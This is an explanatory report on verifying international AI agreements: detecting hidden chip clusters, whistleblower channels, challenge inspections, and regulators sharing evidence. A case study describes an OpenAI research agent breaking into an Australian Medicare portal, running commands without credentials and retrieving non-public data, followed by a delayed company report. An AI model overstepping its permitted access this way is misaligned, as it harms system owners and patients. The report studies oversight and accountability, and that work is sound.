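Electricity records can help if the power company cooperates, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night. However, smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for a large inspectorate to examine one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

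Deliberate concealment makes clusters of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

A cluster that is hard to detect may still be powerful enough to train a capable model. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 46 days to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The same cluster would need more than three years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a project of that size would still require a cluster large enough to spot. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10,000 chips to reach today would take about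 1,100 in two years and 120 in four.

### Research that fits in one server

Finding better training methods may take very little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these advances were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so a team could do such research on hardware it never had to declare. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

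The other half of the advances needed more computing power, and many ideas that work in a small test fail on a larger model. A secret team would therefore need extra chips to test its ideas, and those chips would make the team easier to detect.

The team would also need rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total. They quote the head of one laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget to develop a leading model. Governments could track where a few thousand people work, though this would somewhat reduce those people's privacy. Tracking them will be less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, as Scher expects they may, because anyone can copy a model and the copies won't appear in employment records.

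### What an address changes

These size limits apply to a search that starts with no information. If an informant supplies an address, inspectors can check even a small cluster, because once inside they will recognise racks of chips immediately.

Suppose someone reports that a named site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite pictures and power lines should be enough to support or undermine the claim within days, without the accused's help. They are probably still enough for 10,000, although it may take a visit to tell an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine. For 1,000 chips or fewer, only a visit or a witness who has been inside is likely to settle the claim, and a report that gives only the city is almost useless.

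Inspectors would have no physical way to check a claim that ten people have secretly invented a better training method, so they would have to rely on witnesses, documents and code. Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search of their computers might find records of the work.

A data centre's size also doesn't show how it is being used. A publicly known site with 100,000 chips may still be training a forbidden model. Satellites can give only limited support to an accused state that truthfully denies having a hidden cluster, because finding nothing is weak evidence against clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips.

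### Insiders, interviews and instruments

To learn what chips are doing, inspectors need access to the machines and to the people who run them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. In the first three, security features inside the chips would sign records of their work, devices on the cables between chips would intercept the data they exchange, and power meters and other sensors would show how hard the chips were working. Inspectors would also re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

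Technical checks and human sources can expose different parts of the same violation. Suppose a company declares that a data centre only serves existing models, but sensors show the chips working harder than that would require. Interviewers can then ask staff about the shifts when this happened. To falsify the readings, the company would have to recruit engineers, any of whom might talk. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design.

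An inspectorate could start interviewing people immediately. The devices need years of development, and until then a state could probably get round them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and site inspections only as supplements, because a determined state could evade those too.

The human layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies) work best against large projects. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and probably leave out people such as builders and suppliers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 300 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 95%. With 30 carefully chosen people and a 0.2% chance each, it is only 6%. A small, loyal team would weaken all three layers at once, because they would all depend on the same 30 people.

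Ordinary encryption would not protect insiders from a state that watches their screens and tampers with their messages, so Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send all its relevant staff to an office secured by the inspectorate. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit did not give anyone away. There, an employee would read her employer's declarations about her own work and report anything wrong to the inspectors. Representatives of both sides would supervise without seeing her screen.

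This procedure could reveal a violation that the employee had not recognised, for example if the declaration left out a training run she had worked on. Agreed limits on what she could disclose would protect the company's legitimate secrets. Baker and colleagues also suggest paying rewards only for allegations that inspectors can confirm independently, to discourage fabricated claims.

The visits would least help people at an undeclared laboratory, since they would not be on the list of visitors. An electrician or chip dealer who supplied the laboratory might know something, but companies such as TSMC have too many employees to send them all on visits. For people under less surveillance, Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous internet channels.

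### A draft treaty's procedure for tips

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out how such information would reach inspectors and what would happen next. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

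Under Article X, an "Information Consolidation division" would receive intelligence from states and reports from individuals, who could remain anonymous. Governments could not punish anyone who in good faith gave credible information about a violation, and employers could not enforce confidentiality contracts against such reports. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues included these promises because nothing in the NPT or IAEA safeguards protects informants from their own governments.

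Under the draft agreement, any member country could request a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". If an Executive Council approved the request by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit.

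Twenty visits a year are enough to follow up good tips but not to search a country. If 2,000 buildings in one country could hold 1,000 chips each, inspectors choosing buildings at random would need a century to visit them all. A delay of 24 hours is reasonable when inspectors are looking for hardware, because it would be hard to move thousands of chips past people watching the gates, but it is much too long when they are looking for files. An inspection under Article X would therefore be better at proving that a cluster exists than at showing what its owner had done with it.

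### Who could block an inspection

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and the draft does not require a member to stand aside when it is accused. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which would make the procedure weakest against the two countries that matter most in AI. Another country, such as Brazil, could block an inspection on its territory only if it had joined the Council.

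The accuser would still learn something from a veto. The draft lets the United States and China each run its own verification effort, and either would draw conclusions if the other refused a visit. But a host would breach the draft only by refusing an inspection that the Council had approved, and either country could veto that approval. By contrast, when North Korea refused access in 1993, the IAEA's Board could report a breach.

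It is also unclear who decides what is credible. Article II defines 20 terms, but not "credible". The Council would presumably decide case by case, so an accused member would help judge the evidence against itself. An insider also qualifies for protection only if her information is credible, but she can't know in advance whether others will find it credible.

The word matters even more in Article XII, which covers what Scher and colleagues call protective actions. If a state has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, it may, as a last resort, sabotage the computers or destroy them by military force. Each state makes this decision for itself. A government that could not get consensus for an inspection might therefore claim the right to attack instead, so the draft should make an inspection easier to justify than an attack.

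One remedy would be to set a separate standard of evidence for each response. The 20% probability that justified a visit in the warehouse example would not justify bombing the building. Baker and colleagues list several steps between those extremes. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate one site or group of staff more intensively, request more intrusive checks than usual or demand that some computers stop running during the investigation.

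Article X also weakens its own protection for informants. It requires their identities to be kept secret, but it also requires the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret Chinese cluster, the Chinese government would be entitled to her report. The body could remove her name, but the details might still identify her, as with the memo that only six people had read. American intelligence about China would also go to Beijing, so Washington would have little reason to submit more than a suspected site's address. The agreement needs an exception for reports about the two countries themselves, perhaps with an independent reviewer to read the evidence withheld from the accused country.

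### The inspection nobody has requested

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but their voting rule is almost the reverse. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes, and the accused has no right to refuse the inspection.

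Yet no country has ever used this procedure, as Scher points out, so removing the veto may not be enough. A government that requests an inspection has to explain why it suspects the site, which may endanger a source. It will look foolish or malicious if inspectors find nothing, and the accused can retaliate with a request of its own. The longer nobody makes a request, the more hostile the first one will seem. The IAEA's special inspections became practically unusable in much the same way.

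An AI agreement could reduce this problem by making the visits routine. The United States and China might each choose five sites a year in the other's territory and visit all of them, without giving a reason or asking the Council. Most visits would find nothing, but they would help protect the source of a tip, because a visit prompted by one would look like the rest. Each government would have to accept that the other might pick a military data centre, so they would need to agree beforehand on what inspectors could look at and record.

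## Passing evidence to and between AI regulators

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, but national regulators already take tips about AI companies. Unlike an intelligence service, a regulator can order a company to hand over its records and fine it for giving false answers. But it must also protect the company's trade secrets, hear its side before punishing it and defend the decision in court if the company appeals. An intelligence service can persuade a minister with a report that nobody else sees, but a regulator that fined a company because of a secret memo would probably lose the appeal.

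A regulator can often avoid this problem by treating the tip as a lead. Suppose an engineer reports that her employer hid the results of a safety test on 3 March. If the regulator asks for the results of that test, the company will wonder who knew about it. If the regulator asks for all test records from January to June, the company learns less, and the regulator can use whatever it receives without mentioning the engineer. The EU's AI Act limits this tactic because authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, so an investigator would have to justify asking for six months of records.

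### Who can report, and to whom

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, launched the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report a suspected breach in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who qualify. Other people can use the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but must identify themselves.

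The AI Office promised confidentiality from the start, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). This protection comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, even if it turns out to be wrong. That is a better rule than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, under which protection would depend on whether the whistleblower's information was credible.

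The European Commission's page on its AI whistleblower tool gives no procedure for checking a report. But the tool has a secure inbox, so investigators can question a whistleblower without knowing their name. For instance, they might ask what staff called a test on 3 March, then look for that name in the records the company hands over. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a developer, it has to share its preliminary findings and allow a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

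California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, adds protection for a narrower group, employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors would have to rely on other laws. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting a suspected breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

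### Many tips, few cases

These channels are too new to have much of a record, so an older scheme is a better guide to the quality of tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their information. Scher considers the SEC scheme a direct model for AI and notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

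In the year to September 2024 the SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips, over 14,000 of them from two people. Including other complaints and referrals, it received about 45,000 reports and brought 583 enforcement actions, or one for every 77 reports. This ratio doesn't measure how many reports were true or useful, because several people may report the same fraud, some cases start without a tip and investigations often take years. But a new AI regulator should expect to close most of its files without taking action.

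Paying only for successful tips discourages fabrication more than it discourages speculation. Suppose a report takes an hour to write and has a one in 1,000 chance of earning $1 million. That hour is worth $1,000 on average, so people have reason to report even vague suspicions, which the regulator then has to read.

A competitor may complain even if no reward is offered, because even a false complaint could occupy a rival's engineers for months or delay its next model. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that companies may use the EU's complaints tool. Complainants must identify themselves, so the AI Office can at least consider what they might gain. To hide its involvement, a competitor could buy shares in its rival or pay one of the rival's contractors, then try to use the anonymous channel.

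The complaint may still be true. A competitor's engineers might be the first to notice that a rival's model performs better than its declared computing would explain. The regulator should therefore check the complaint like any other lead, but should not show the complainant the records it obtains. Otherwise, companies could use complaints to discover each other's trade secrets.

### OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach

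Sometimes the company reports itself, as OpenAI did after its agent entered the Australian health portal in June 2026. The agent was an internal model that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, and the portal provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the breach, OpenAI reported it to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not see the email until the following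 afternoon.

In the email, OpenAI's team said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The team said it had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials such as passwords. The team also offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

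Services Australia checked this account. Its testers confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, and the agency took the portal offline that evening. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, which contacted OpenAI the next day. By 18 September, Services Australia staff were comparing their logs with the email to see whether the agent had done anything else.

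They were still doing this when an official told the minister's office in a briefing that there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The list closely resembles the one in OpenAI's email, so the briefing may partly have repeated the company's claim. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* later contradicted the briefing, and Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* also includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. If they are right, both the company's first account and the minister's briefing were wrong on a point that is important to anyone securing a network. OpenAI may have made an honest mistake, but the minister would still have been misled.

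Outsiders could not even agree whether the agent had hacked the portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site's code and found that it sent visitors to an entry point that required no login. He suggested that the agent might have simply followed the site's instructions. The email and the testers' findings make this less likely, because they describe a flaw beyond the missing login requirement. But when Martin wrote on 25 September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which would have been the best evidence.

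Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. This shows the main weakness of relying on a developer's account. Australia could check what OpenAI told it, but had little chance of finding what OpenAI had missed or left out. Suppose a company's agents break into ten sites, and the company finds six of the break-ins and reports five. A regulator that checks all five reports will find them accurate, and may wrongly conclude that the company has been completely open.

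Few regulators could repeat OpenAI's search. The company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, partly with its own AI models. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the same hearing it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. The politicians could not check this claim either.

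If a developer waits to notify a victim, the victim may lose the evidence it needs to check the developer's account. If the portal had kept its logs for only 60 days, Services Australia would have had nothing from June to compare with the email. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that it would now notify victims even with partial information. OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. Early reports will probably contain more mistakes, so a company should say which parts it has confirmed and correct the rest as it learns more.

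Companies can still choose whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders could not see what investigators had confirmed.

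A deadline would make companies report sooner, but it would not show whether they had reported everything. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended a better answer to that problem, which was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. An expert who could read the agents' logs could compare them with the company's draft report before the company submitted it. She would need to choose which logs to read, because otherwise she would still be relying on the company's selection.

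### From one regulator to another

Information about the breach moved slowly even within the Australian government. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Passing evidence to another country's regulator is harder, because the sender has to consider foreign law and may lose control of the evidence.

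The AI Act allows the Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. AI regulators could base such an arrangement on the multilateral memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which securities regulators have used since 2002.

A securities regulator can sign the memorandum only if it has the legal power to obtain evidence such as bank and trading records and to share it with foreign regulators. To request help, it describes the suspected breach and explains why it needs the information. It may use what it receives to enforce securities law, including in court, but using it for an unrelated purpose requires the consent of the regulator that supplied it, which is a form of originator control. Regulators now handle thousands of requests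 a year, and can also send each other information without being asked.

A regulator can refuse a request on several grounds, including the national interest. China's securities regulator signed the memorandum in 2007, but American regulators then spent years trying to get the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. Governments would probably refuse more often if a request concerned an AI model they considered important to national security.

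Competition authorities often share evidence with the company's consent instead. When two companies need several countries' approval for a merger, they may sign waivers that let the authorities discuss their confidential files, because they want quick and consistent decisions. An AI company might sign a waiver for similar reasons if it wanted several governments to test a new model before release. A company hiding a training run would have no reason to sign one, so regulators investigating covert work would need something closer to the IOSCO memorandum.

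Even with an agreement, a regulator should consider how much to send. Suppose an engineer tells the EU's AI Office that her employer's agents broke into an Australian hospital and that managers decided not to report it. The hospital can check its own logs, so Australia needs only the hospital's name and the date. If the AI Office sends the engineer's full report, it has to trust Australia to keep it secret. The Medicare emails became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. Under the IOSCO memorandum, a regulator that faces a legal demand for shared information must notify the supplier before it complies. That notice might not prevent publication, so the AI Office should remove anything that could identify the engineer before it sends her report.
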